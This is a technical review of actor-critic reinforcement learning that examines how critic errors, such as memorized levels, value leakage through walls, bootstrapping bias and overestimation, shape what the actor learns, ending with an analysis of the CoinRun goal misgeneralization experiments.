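Value estimates within an episode also support the idea that the critic memorizes levels. In a game with a single reward at the end, the true value rises steadily as the agent gets closer to it. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, the estimates over one Ninja episode rose in nearly a straight line, as if the critic had learned how many steps were left. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this trend.

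On the training levels, the background does predict the return, so using it makes the critic more accurate. The errors appear in new levels, where a level with a black background may be long or short. These errors are not consistently too high or too low, and the agent can't change the background. Memorized details like this should therefore produce noise and poor performance in new levels, not a goal that the agent pursues everywhere.

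### How a shared network passes the critic's features to the actor

These details can reach the actor even if the critic's estimates never bias an update. Many PPO agents that learn from images use a single network for both jobs. Its layers turn the screen into a set of features, and two small output heads turn those features into action probabilities and a value estimate. Training maximizes one combined objective:

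J = J_policy − α_v · L_value + α_s · S

Here J_policy is the actor's objective, L_value is the critic's squared error, S is a bonus for varied behaviour, and the α's are weights. The gradient of L_value changes the shared layers as well as the critic's own head.

Suppose λ = 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline and the actor's average update is unbiased. The shared layers learn a feature that responds to a black background because it helps the critic predict returns. The actor's head also receives this feature. If jumping early happened to work in the black training levels, the actor's update can connect black backgrounds to early jumps. The agent then jumps too soon in a new level with a black background.

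This agent has learned to act differently when it sees a black background, but it does not seek black backgrounds out. Sharing a network with the critic can make the actor sensitive to the critic's features without adding anything like a second reward.

Raileanu and Fergus report that earlier attempts to fix this only by giving the actor and critic separate networks made training much worse. The actor's gradients are sparse and noisy, which makes it hard for its network to learn useful features without the critic's steadier gradients. Their algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks but also trains the actor's network to predict advantages, which depend less than values do on how many steps are left. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network cannot use them to predict which of two moments in an episode came first.

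The agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and were then tested on new ones. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC scored 162 on the test levels and IDAAC 164. The best competing method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which separates most of the actor's training from the critic's, scored 152. DAAC and IDAAC outscored PPG only on the new levels. On the training levels, PPG scored 145, DAAC 131 and IDAAC 132.

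Raileanu and Fergus tested two simplified versions of DAAC on four games. One kept the separate critic but trained the actor's network to predict values instead of advantages. The other predicted advantages but used a single network for the actor and critic. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels. This fits the view that learning to predict values gives the actor's network features that transfer badly, even when a separate critic estimates values. Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had higher test scores and less accurate critics. This is weaker evidence, because adding levels could improve the actor and make values harder to predict without either effect causing the other.

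Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) later examined what the networks' features contain in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. The table gives their results for PPO on Procgen as the percentage change when the actor and critic have separate networks instead of a shared one.

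| What the features reveal | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate networks, the level was easier to identify from the critic's features and harder to identify from the actor's, as expected from Raileanu and Fergus's argument. Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with the example of an inspector on an assembly line, who must accept good parts and reject faulty ones. The inspector only needs to know whether the current part is faulty to choose an action, but predicting the return requires knowing how many parts are left, which differs between levels. Agents with separate networks also outperformed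 agents with a shared network that had four times as many parameters, so the extra capacity of a second network does not explain their advantage.

Surprisingly, the table shows that the separate actor's features revealed 37% more about the return, although no gradient from the value loss reached its network. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor's network had become better at extracting information about value, or whether the critic had steered the actor toward observations that contain more of it. They found that the observations did contain more, while the fraction that the network extracted stayed about the same. They conclude that, in PPO at least, the critic influenced which data the actor collected.

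The separated agents also played better, and a better policy visits different states, which could explain the result without any steering by the critic. But the researchers saw a similar effect when they changed only the critic, by giving it an extra training task that arranges its features according to differences in value. In most cases the actor's observations then carried more information about value, even though performance generally fell. This suggests that a separate critic can redirect behaviour through the advantage estimates alone. A critic used only as a baseline can't change the average update, so the effect more likely comes from bootstrapping. The finding doesn't show that the actor went where the critic's estimates were too high, because mutual information does not distinguish overrated states from underrated ones.

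The actor and critic may not need completely separate networks. Nafi, Ali and Hsu, in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four designs that share all, two thirds, one third or none of a 15-layer image network. On 15 of the 16 Procgen games, sharing the first two thirds worked about as well as sharing nothing, or better. The early layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes, which both the actor and critic can use.

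The exception was Plunder, where only full separation worked. The agent fires at pirate ships while a green bar at the top of the screen counts down to the end of the episode. The bar predicts the return well, so the critic is right to use it. Maps of the pixels that most affected each output showed that the partly shared actor responded to the whole bar, while the fully separate actor responded to the end of the bar and to the enemy ships. Nafi and colleagues hypothesize that the value function made the shared features depend more on the bar. Unlike a memorized background, the bar appears in every level, so an actor that depends on it could make the same mistake in every level.

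### Values that leak through walls

A neural network shares its weights across states, so it tends to smooth over places where the true value changes abruptly. Bootstrapping can then spread the resulting error to distant states. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018).

In their experiments, an agent moves at random through an area of 400 by 300 units, taking steps of 20 units. It cannot cross walls, and it earns a reward of 30 in a small circular zone. The critic, a small network that receives only the agent's two coordinates, learned from 100 recorded paths of up to 2,000 steps each, with γ = 0.99. The researchers trained one version on complete observed returns and another on TD errors, then compared both with averages over 1,000 simulated paths from each point on a grid.

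One map has two closed rooms with a reward zone only in the lower one, so every point in the upper room has a true value of zero. The critic trained with observed returns made errors only near the wall, while the critic trained with TD errors also overrated points far into the upper room and appeared to underrate the room with the reward. On an S-shaped map, the TD critic overrated the middle corridor, where the true value was close to zero, because value estimates had spread through the walls on both sides.

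A point just above the wall has almost the same coordinates as a point just below it, so a smooth network gives the upper point some of the lower room's value. That estimate then becomes part of the target for points one step farther from the wall, whose estimates become part of the target for the next points, so the error spreads away from the wall. When the critic trains on observed returns, the target everywhere in the upper room is 0, and the error does not spread this way.

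Penedones and colleagues also worked out a case in which leakage must occur. An agent walks along a row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any cell after the first, it steps away from cell 0 with probability p, which is less than one half, and toward it with probability q = 1 − p. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. But the estimate for cell 0 is stuck at some positive number α, as it might be next to a wall with something valuable behind it. TD learning then settles on

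V(s) = α · rˢ, where r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

The closer γ is to 1, the farther the error spreads. With p = 0.4, the estimate ten cells from the wall is about 5% of α if γ = 0.9, 64% if γ = 0.99 and 95% if γ = 0.999.

The study did not train an actor, but the formula shows what one would learn from a one-step update. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, r is about 0.956. A step toward the wall produces a positive TD error, about 3.4% of the estimate for the cell the agent enters, and a step away produces a negative one. In every cell but the first, these errors average to zero under the random policy, so the critic's average update is also zero. The actor, however, would still be rewarded for each step toward the wall, even though it can never cross it.

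The researchers explain the spread with a result by Ollivier (2018), who showed that for policies like this random walk, TD learning minimizes a weighted mixture of two errors. The critic's error in each state has a weight of 1 − γ, and the difference between its errors in neighbouring states has a weight of γ. At γ = 0.99, the second counts 99 times as much as the first, so TD learning favours similar errors across many states over one sharp jump in error between neighbours.

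Only differences in the critic's errors affect the actor, so overrating all the states in a room by about the same amount does little damage to choices within that room. The actor can go wrong at a junction between an overrated area and one that the critic rates correctly. For example, a dead end that looks like the approach to a treasure room could attract the actor for as long as the network represents the two similarly.

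To check that similarity caused the TD critic's error, Penedones and colleagues used their knowledge of the S-shaped map to transform the coordinates so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart. This greatly reduced the error. Features that a network learned from the recorded paths, without knowledge of the map, reduced it less but still significantly.

Leakage is therefore a systematic error, and collecting more data from the same policy may not remove it. Whether it produces a proxy goal depends on what makes the states similar. If they share a visible feature that recurs across levels, such as the decoration of treasure rooms, the critic could overrate that feature wherever it appears. If only the layout of one map makes them similar, the error stays on that map. The experiments used a tiny network and a policy that never changed, so they do not show how often either case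 occurs in a working agent.

### Accurate on average, wrong about the choice

The critic's loss also causes systematic errors. Because the loss is usually averaged over the states the current policy visits, a critic with limited capacity will fit common states well and rare ones badly, even if the best action depends on the rare ones.

*Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two levers. The first always gives a reward of 2 and the second always gives a reward of 1. The critic has a single weight, ω, and estimates the first lever's reward as −2ω and the second's as ω, so no value of ω makes both estimates correct.

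If the actor pulls the better lever with probability p, the squared error is lowest at

ω = (1 − 5p) / (1 + 3p).

With p = 0.1, ω is about 0.38, so the critic estimates the better lever at −0.77 and the worse one at 0.38. The actor then pulls the better lever even less often, which gives the error in that lever's estimate even less weight in the critic's loss. As p approaches 0, the estimates approach −2 and 1, and the loss falls to zero even though the critic ranks the levers in the wrong order. According to the paper, this happens when p starts below 2/5, but minimizing the loss as printed gives a threshold of 1/5. The p = 0.1 used here is below both.

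Vaswani and colleagues propose a different loss, which they derive from a lower bound on how much the next update will improve the policy. For a choice with several actions, it is

average of (Q − Q̂) + (1/c) · log of the average of exp(−c(Q − Q̂)),

where Q is an action's true value, Q̂ is the critic's estimate, c is a positive constant, and the averages follow the actor's current probabilities. If every estimate is off by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero. In the lever example this happens at ω = −1/3. The estimates are then 2/3 and −1/3, each too low by 4/3, but the better lever is correctly ahead by 1. The critic is wrong about both payoffs and right about the choice.

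They also compared the two losses in Cliff World, a small gridworld, with critics that had 80, 60 or 40 features. To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained the critics on exact values, without bootstrapping. With 80 features, every agent found the best policy at nearly the same speed. With 60 or 40, the agents whose critics minimized squared error settled on a worse policy, while those with the new loss still found the best one. A critic that minimized squared error in the advantages also usually led to the best policy, which suggests that much of the problem came from critics using capacity to fit the overall level of the values.

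A critic that is too small can keep the actor making a wrong choice indefinitely, so its errors can do more than slow learning. But the mismatch does not favor any particular feature for the agent to pursue. In the lever example, the direction of the error comes from the critic's odd design and the actor's initial habits, and in Cliff World the problem disappeared once the critic was large enough.

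## Does further training correct the critic, so that its errors only slow learning?

When a critic overrates a state, the actor visits it more often, and those visits supply the data that lower the estimate. According to the view that critic error only slows learning, overrating is therefore temporary. The agent wastes some episodes on the state, finds no reward, and then behaves as if the error had never existed. Engineers sometimes exploit this effect by starting every estimate too high, so that the agent tries everything at least once.

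This account is largely right for a critic that stores a separate value for each state and learns from the actor's current behaviour. It is less reliable when the critic has to generalize, when it learns from old data, and when its estimates are too low instead of too high.

### How visits correct an overrated state

At the fork from the earlier example, climbing the ladder leads to a dead end that the critic estimates at 8, and walking right leads to a state that it correctly estimates at 6. Suppose the episode ends at the dead end with no reward, and the critic has a learning rate of 0.1. The target is 0 on every visit, so each visit lowers the estimate by a tenth, from 8 to 7.2, 6.48 and 5.83. After three visits the estimate is below 6, so walking right earns more credit than climbing. After twenty visits it is below 1.

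How far the actor strays in the meantime depends on how fast it learns compared with the critic. Suppose the actor climbs with probability p, which starts at one half, and has a single weight x, the logarithm of the odds of climbing. With one-step updates, the average changes per episode are

Δx = α · p(1−p) · (V − 6)
ΔV = −η · p · V

Here V is the estimate for the dead end, α is the actor's step size and η is the critic's. For small steps, dividing one equation by the other removes the number of episodes. The actor's preference for climbing peaks when V reaches 6, at the point where

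x + eˣ = 1 + 0.274 · α/η.

The peak chance of climbing therefore depends only on the ratio of the two step sizes. With equal step sizes, it never exceeds 53%. If the actor's step size is a hundred times the critic's, it reaches 96%, but the agent still eventually stops climbing, because climbing so often keeps giving it evidence against climbing.

The critic's errors take longer to correct on long routes. Suppose a fifty-step corridor leads to no reward, but the critic estimates the value of every state in it at 0.9. If the critic learns from one-step targets, the first trip lowers only the last state's estimate, and later trips spread the correction back toward the fork. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last state's estimate halves after about seven trips, while the first state's takes about 490 trips to halve. Longer targets, which include more observed rewards, would speed this up.

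A temporary error can also leave a permanent preference. In the first example, the actor unlearns climbing only because walking right is better. Suppose instead that the ladder leads to a state worth 6, the same as walking right, but the critic again starts with an estimate of 8. Once the estimate has fallen to 6, climbing and walking right earn equal credit on average, so no update reverses the preference for climbing that the actor acquired while the estimate was too high.

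| Actor's step size ÷ critic's | Ladder worth 0: highest chance of climbing | Ladder worth 6: final chance of climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 53% | 69% |
| 10 | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, the critic ends up exactly right and the agent loses no reward, so the preference would not show in its training score. A bonus for varied behaviour, which many PPO agents have, would gradually remove the preference. Without that bonus, the critic's early error determines which of two equally good routes the agent takes.

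### What the convergence theorems assume

Theorems about two-timescale algorithms support the optimistic view. These algorithms update the actor and the critic together, but the actor's step sizes shrink faster, so the ratio in the table approaches zero. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to keep up with it.

Konda and Tsitsiklis proved an early result of this kind in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*. If the critic learns from complete observed returns, the true gradient of the agent's performance comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again as training continues. If the critic bootstraps, the size of the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen threshold, as long as the λ used to train the critic is close enough to 1. The gradient can be zero even at a policy far from the best one, because a zero gradient means only that no small change to the actor's weights would improve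 performance to first order.

The proof requires every action to keep a positive probability in every state. It also requires a reference state that the agent reaches within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability, whatever its policy. The critic must be a weighted sum of features, including the compatible features that Sutton and colleagues showed keep the critic's errors out of the actor's average update. The theorem therefore applies to critics whose remaining errors do little or no harm, and it does not show that training removes those errors.

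Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural actor–critic algorithms*, dropped the compatibility requirement and gave the first convergence proofs for algorithms in which the actor bootstraps too. They still assumed a critic that is linear in its weights. For a critic that has fully settled on its estimates for the current policy, they showed that the actor's average update is

∇J + Σ_s d(s) [∇V̄(s) − ∇V̂(s)].

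Here ∇J is the true gradient and d(s) is how often the policy visits state s. V̂(s) is the critic's settled estimate, and V̄(s) is the average one-step target, computed from the reward and the critic's estimate of the next state. The sum is the bias that remains after the critic has learned everything it can about the current policy.

Another of their results shows where this bias points. The gap V̄(s) − V̂(s) averages to zero over the states the policy visits, whatever the policy. Differentiating that identity gives another expression for the bias:

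−Σ_s ∇d(s) [V̄(s) − V̂(s)].

The bracketed term is the average TD error in state s. It is negative when the critic's estimate is too high given the reward and the next estimate. Because of the minus sign in front, the bias pushes the actor to visit such states more often, so even a critic that has finished learning can keep directing the actor toward states that it overrates by this measure.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the actor converges to the neighbourhood of a local optimum if this bias is small enough for every policy the actor passes through. They say the most important open question is how good the solution is. If the critic stores a separate value for each state, the bias is zero and the critic's errors only slow learning, at least on the way to a local optimum.

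### How fast the error shrinks, and what is left

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, calculated how long convergence takes. Their critic is also linear, and they assume that rewards are bounded, that small changes to the actor's weights change the policy smoothly, and that under any fixed policy the agent quickly forgets where it started. With the best choice of step sizes, the smallest expected squared gradient over the first t steps is at most

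O(ε_app) + O(t^(−2/5)),

ignoring logarithms. The second term is the slowdown. Making it ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps.

The first term does not depend on t, so further training does not reduce it. ε_app is the typical error of a fully settled critic over the states the policy visits, taken for the policy where this error is largest. It is zero if the critic's features can represent the true values of every policy. Otherwise, the theorem allows the actor to stop improving while the true gradient is still substantial.

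Later work has relaxed the requirement that the actor learn much more slowly than the critic. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, Chen and Zhao (2022) prove convergence to a near-stationary point when the actor and a linear critic learn on the same timescale, with one new sample per actor step. A fast actor therefore does not by itself prevent the critic's errors from being corrected. Chen and Zhao's algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach an accuracy of ε, compared with 1/ε^2.5 for Wu and colleagues, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

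*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives a stronger kind of guarantee, that with high probability the actor's weights enter a region around their target setting and stay there permanently. The bound in the paper's abstract shrinks toward zero with more training, but the full theorem also contains a term proportional to the square root of ε_app. The proof assumes that performance is a strongly concave function of the actor's weights, like a hill with a single peak and no flat stretches.

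Panda and Bhatnagar also ran the algorithm on three simple tasks (balancing a pole, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack) and found that the actor's distance from the best weights fell steadily. These tasks have no formula for the best weights, so the researchers estimated them by running the same algorithm for a long time and averaging the results. The experiment therefore shows that the runs settle, but it could not reveal a biased critic that led every run to the same wrong weights.

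These proofs all cover critics that are linear in their weights, whereas modern PPO agents use deep networks. They also all measure success by the score on the training task, so an actor could succeed by that measure and still have learned a proxy goal.

### Underrated states

The correcting loop depends on visits, and the agent visits an underrated state less often. Suppose the ladder leads to treasure worth 12, but the critic initially estimates it at 4, while walking right is still worth 6. As with the dead end, the critic's error is 8 and its initial estimates favor the wrong route by 2, but the error is now an underestimate instead of an overestimate.

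With equal step sizes, the chance of climbing dips to 46% and then recovers, much as it did in the other direction. It falls to 13% at a ratio of 10, and to about three in a trillion at a ratio of 100. With a critic learning rate of 0.01, raising the estimate from 4 to 6 would take about 29 climbs, and the agent would need more than a trillion episodes on average to make them. At the same ratio, the critic's overestimate of the dead end was corrected, because the actor kept going there.

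The convergence theorems do little to rule out this trap. The true gradient for the actor's weight is 6p(1−p), which is about 0.00000000002 when the agent almost never climbs. The agent is therefore so close to a stationary point that it easily passes the test Wu and colleagues use, although it earns half of what it could. The positive probabilities that Konda and Tsitsiklis require can also be far too small to matter in a training run of realistic length. Panda and Bhatnagar's concavity assumption would rule out the trap, but it fails even in this example, because performance is an S-shaped function of the actor's weight.

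This complicates the advice from Cheng and colleagues' theorems to prefer low estimates. Their heuristic was fixed before training, but a learned critic depends on the actor's visits, and an estimate that is too low can discourage the visits that would correct it. For a critic that learns only from those visits, an estimate that is too high is the safer mistake, provided that the agent can tolerate the visits.

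An uncorrected low estimate usually means a worse final policy, because the agent misses a reward. It could also produce a lasting aversion. If the critic underrated ladders, perhaps because early attempts to climb them went badly, the actor could learn to avoid ladders everywhere, even in levels where climbing is the only way to the coin. Visits tend to correct attractions but not aversions, because the agent rarely visits what it avoids, so the critic errors that last longest in this kind of training should more often be aversions. None of the convergence studies tested this. A bonus for varied behaviour would weaken the effect, because the agent would still sometimes visit what it had learned to avoid.

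### Old data and a changing policy

Many algorithms for robotics train off-policy, on a large store of past experience, because new experience is hard to collect. This weakens the link between where the actor goes and what the critic corrects. Suppose the store holds a million steps and each critic update draws 256 of them at random. If the actor has just spent its first thousand steps in an overrated area, those steps make up 0.1% of the store, and only about one update in four will include any of them. The critic will still correct the error eventually if the agent keeps collecting experience, but if the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, the critic may never correct it.

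Off-policy learning can also make the critic unstable. *Functional Critic Modeling for Provably Convergent Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem, known as the deadly triad. The combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data can prevent TD learning from converging even if the policy never changes. The data include some states more or less often than the actor would visit them, so an update that reduces the critic's error in some states can increase it in others.

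A second difficulty is that the correct values change with the policy while the critic is learning them. For example, the ledge in front of the pit is worth 3 when the actor clears the pit in half of its attempts, and 5.4 when it succeeds in 90% of them. A critic that still outputs 3 after this improvement underrates the ledge, which delays the actor's learning to go there. If the actor had instead lost the skill, perhaps while learning something else, the critic would overrate the ledge until its estimate caught up.

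Wu and colleagues' analysis includes a separate term for this lag. If the actor moves much more slowly than the critic, the critic's error comes mainly from noise in the data. Otherwise, it comes mainly from policy drift. In their theorem, both contributions shrink because the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, so the guarantee doesn't cover training with constant step sizes.

According to Bai and colleagues, the usual remedies are to update the policy slowly or to update the critic many times for each new piece of experience, and both make learning less efficient. They add that most successful off-policy algorithms stabilize the critic by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of it, and that none of these algorithms has been proven to converge when the critic must generalize.

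Bai and colleagues propose a functional critic, which takes the policy as an extra input. An ordinary critic has to revise its estimates after every change in the actor, but a functional critic learns how values depend on the policy, so it can estimate the values of a slightly changed policy from what it learned about earlier ones. They prove convergence without requiring the actor to learn more slowly than the critic, provided the critic is linear in features known in advance. They also report preliminary results on two simulated control tasks, in which a neural-network version compares favourably with a leading method.

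Lag by itself only slows learning, because the critic's outdated estimates keep moving toward the right values. Under the deadly triad, the estimates may never settle, so further training may not correct them.

### Overestimation and the paired-critic remedy

Algorithms whose actor learns only from an action-scoring critic tend to overestimate the value of actions, because they select actions for their high estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 6, and the critic independently estimates each at either 4 or 8 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 8 three times out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 7. If the critic bootstraps from that estimate, the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

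The 2018 paper *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* introduced a remedy called TD3. It trains two critics toward a shared target that uses the lower of their two estimates. The actor learns only from the first critic. In the example, if the second critic independently makes the same kind of errors, the target averages 5.5 instead of 7, which is 0.5 too low rather than 1 too high. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds noise to the action used in the target so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow peak in the estimates.

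Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates makes the critic pessimistic. This suits off-policy learning, because the actor may favor an overrated action for a long time if the stored data contain no examples of it to correct the estimate. However, the algorithm may also underrate good actions that it has seldom tried, since two critics are likely to disagree most where they have little data. The later high-update methods that Bai and colleagues describe combine such safeguards with more frequent critic updates.

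### Runs that never recovered

In *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods*, Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues tested what happens when the critic's errors are severe. Their simplest task is to bring a point on a plane to the origin without pushing it too hard. At each step, the point moves by the push plus a little noise, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the origin and the square of the push. The task has an exact solution, so the researchers could compare the critic's estimates with the true values. A bad policy drives the point farther away at every step, and the penalty grows without limit.

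The first algorithm tested was deterministic policy gradient (DPG), an off-policy algorithm whose actor follows the slope of the critic's estimates. The critic was linear in its weights, but its features were not compatible with the actor. In an illustration with ten runs, three failed to converge. In a larger test of fifty runs, each lasting 12,000 steps, DPG diverged 24 times and TD3 twice.

The critic in these runs had 35 weights, for features up to the third power of the position and the push. The true values contain only squares and products, so this critic could have represented them exactly, but the extra features allowed it to overfit. When the critic had only the 15 features up to the second power, all the algorithms performed about equally well. This is good evidence that the critic's errors caused the failures, since the task and the algorithms stayed the same.

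The experiment also shows a limit of the convergence theorems. The larger critic could represent the true values, so ε_app was zero, and under the theorem of Wu and colleagues no permanent error would remain. But the experiment broke other assumptions of that theorem. The algorithm learned from stored data, the penalties had no upper limit, and a policy that drives the point away forever never settles into a regular pattern of visits to states. The critic's nominal learning rate was twenty times the actor's, but the critic still did not keep up with the actor.

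Some of the instability came from the task itself. In a separate comparison, REINFORCE, which has no critic, diverged in 13 of 50 runs. It learns from complete observed returns, and noise in those returns alone can push a policy past the point where the system becomes unstable. Critic error is therefore one of several causes of divergence here, though changing the features showed that it was decisive for DPG.

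Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the actor for the critic's squared TD error, so that it avoids large steps while the critic is badly inconsistent. With this penalty, DPG found the best policy in all fifty runs. Together, the penalty and TD3's own safeguard prevented divergence, but they slowed learning so much that TD3 never reached the best policy within 12,000 steps.

For critics that score states, the penalty amounts to subtracting a multiple of the squared TD error from the advantage. It therefore also reduces the credit for actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. With a multiple of 0.1, the starting value on this task, an action with a TD error of +8 would receive a credit of 1.6, and one with a TD error above +10 would receive negative credit. An agent that found the underrated treasure would get much less encouragement to return, at least until the multiple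 shrank, as it does during training.

The divergent runs show that critic error can do more than slow learning, because they ended with a much worse final policy. But an agent that drives the point toward infinity is not competently pursuing some other goal. In the four-room maze of Wen and colleagues, critic error slowed learning instead. Neither experiment tested whether the agent had learned a different goal.

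### When there is no error to correct

All the correcting mechanisms start from a difference between what the critic predicts and what follows. If a feature always accompanies the reward, as the banner accompanied the key, there is no such difference, and the critic can keep relying on the banner at zero loss.

The convergence theorems do not address this problem, because the quantities they bound do not depend on what would happen at a banner without a key. The agent may still reach the best possible score. If training continued on levels that separated banners from keys, the first banner without a key would produce a TD error of −9, and correction could begin. An agent that has stopped learning would not be corrected. The claim that critic error only slows learning can therefore be true even if the agent ends up pursuing banners, since its critic would have made no errors in training.

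## What did the CoinRun experiment find about the goals of actor and critic?

In CoinRun, the end wall corresponds to the banner and the coin to the key. After training their agent, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the wall and examined the actor and the critic separately. They found that both had come to depend on the wrong thing, though it was different for each.

### The agent and its training

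The agent learned with PPO from screen pixels. Its actor and critic were small networks on top of a shared convolutional network. The agent had no memory of earlier frames. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95.

Langosco and colleagues plot a typical test episode in which the agent reaches the end wall after about 35 steps. In a training level of that length, only about 17% of the credit for the first move would come directly from the coin, and the rest through the critic.

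The trained agent reliably reached the coin in levels like those it had trained on. When the researchers put the coin at a random accessible spot, the agent generally ran or jumped past it to the end of the level. This happened across several training runs.

An agent that behaves this way might have learned to get to the end wall or to keep moving right. Both goals produce the same behavior in ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps moving right ends up pressed against the wall. The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent can walk through.

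| Possible goal | Coin moved, solid end wall | Coin moved, permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Get to the end wall | Passes the coin, ends at the wall | Passes the coin, stays at the wall |
| Move right | Passes the coin, ends at the wall | Passes the coin, goes through the wall |

### What raised the critic's estimates

Langosco and colleagues first recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. On average, the output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic therefore overrated a bare end wall, giving it about the same value as a wall with a coin beside it.

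The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They warn against drawing many further conclusions from the maps. The sign of the effect was often hard to interpret (buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so they looked only at its size. They conclude that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, but the coin may still matter somewhat. The image comparison is better evidence because it compares scenes with and without a whole coin, while the maps cover only small pixel changes.

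The critic's estimates may have been right to rise toward the end of the level in training, because the true value rises there too. Distance alone explains little of the increase. With γ = 0.999, a coin reward of 10 that is 35 steps away is worth 9.66 now, only about 3% less. But the agent can die on the way, and every obstacle it clears improves its chance of getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the returns the agent actually earned, and the estimates may have risen more steeply than the true value. Any excess would have pushed the actor toward the end wall, where the coin was in training anyway.

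### Through the wall

In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's output typically peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, and kept heading right. If the episodes were independent, the true rate of going through is unlikely to be below about 97%. An actor that sought out the states its critic rates highest would have stopped just left of the wall, or come back after overshooting.

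Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The wall is a proxy for the coin, and it fails when the coin moves. Moving right is in turn a proxy for getting to the wall, and it fails when the agent can pass through the wall. They conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the data.

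The difference probably arises because the two networks have different outputs. The critic assigns a number to a picture, so it needs something in the picture that distinguishes the end of a level from the middle, and the wall does that. The actor assigns probabilities to buttons. In training, "right" was nearly always a good button to press, wherever the agent was, so the actor could do well without representing a destination. Both networks worked from the same features, so the actor also had access to information about the wall.

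### How much this says about the critic's influence

The permeable wall is strong evidence against the boldest version of the claim, that a trained actor pursues whatever its critic rates highest. This actor did not, and it ran past the critic's peak without hesitation. (A planning agent that used the same critic to choose between outcomes would presumably have stopped at the wall, but the CoinRun agent does not plan with its critic.)

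The critic may still have helped form the goal "move right". In training, its estimates rose toward the right, and at λ = 0.95 they carried most of the credit for early moves. No training level continued past the wall, and touching the coin ended the episode, so the actor never received an update about what to do at a bare wall or beyond one. Suppose the critic's estimates on the way to the wall are 4, 6 and 8, and that it would output 5 for the unfamiliar scene on the other side. Each step to the right in training raises the estimate by 2 and earns credit. The step from 8 to 5 would earn a penalty, but no training level contains it, so an actor that had followed its critic throughout training could still walk through the wall.

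The experiment also gives no reason to think that the critic caused the actor's proxy goal of moving right. Going right led to the coin every time in training, so the reward fits that goal just as well as the critic's estimates do. An agent that learned only from complete returns, with no bootstrapping, would have received credit for the same moves.

As with the banner and the key, if a critic that responded to the coin would have output the same estimates in training, then a critic's hidden dependence on the wall cannot explain, through its estimates, why the actor runs past coins. The critic could still have influenced the actor in two other ways. Because the two shared most of their network, the critic's training could have shaped the features available to the actor. The critic's estimates must also have been poor early in training, when they might have pushed the actor toward one rule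 or the other. Langosco and colleagues' measurements come from the finished agent, so they do not test either possibility.

The same reasoning supports the researchers' remark about the permeable wall, that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. A critic that correctly valued coins wherever they lay would have output nearly the same estimates on the training levels as the actual critic, so the actor could still have learned to move right. Improving the critic would therefore help correct an agent's goals only if training included levels where the better estimates made a difference.

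Langosco and colleagues looked inside the critic only in CoinRun, and their other experiments measured behavior. In one, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. As with the shields in the monster gridworld, this behavior does not require any critic error in training.

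### Moving the coin in a few levels

In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Very little reward is at stake in the training levels where the coin is placed at random. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It still got the coin in 59.13% of them, mostly by bumping into it on the way. If an agent that ignores coins also misses about 41% of them in the 2% of training levels with random placement, it gives up roughly 0.8% of the total reward available. That was apparently enough to teach the agent to go for the coin.

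Placing the coin randomly changes what both the actor and the critic learn, so the result does not show which of them had to change. The critic's estimate is too high at a wall with no coin, so it starts to fall. Independently, the actor gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin in the middle of a level. Either effect could have weakened the goal of moving right.

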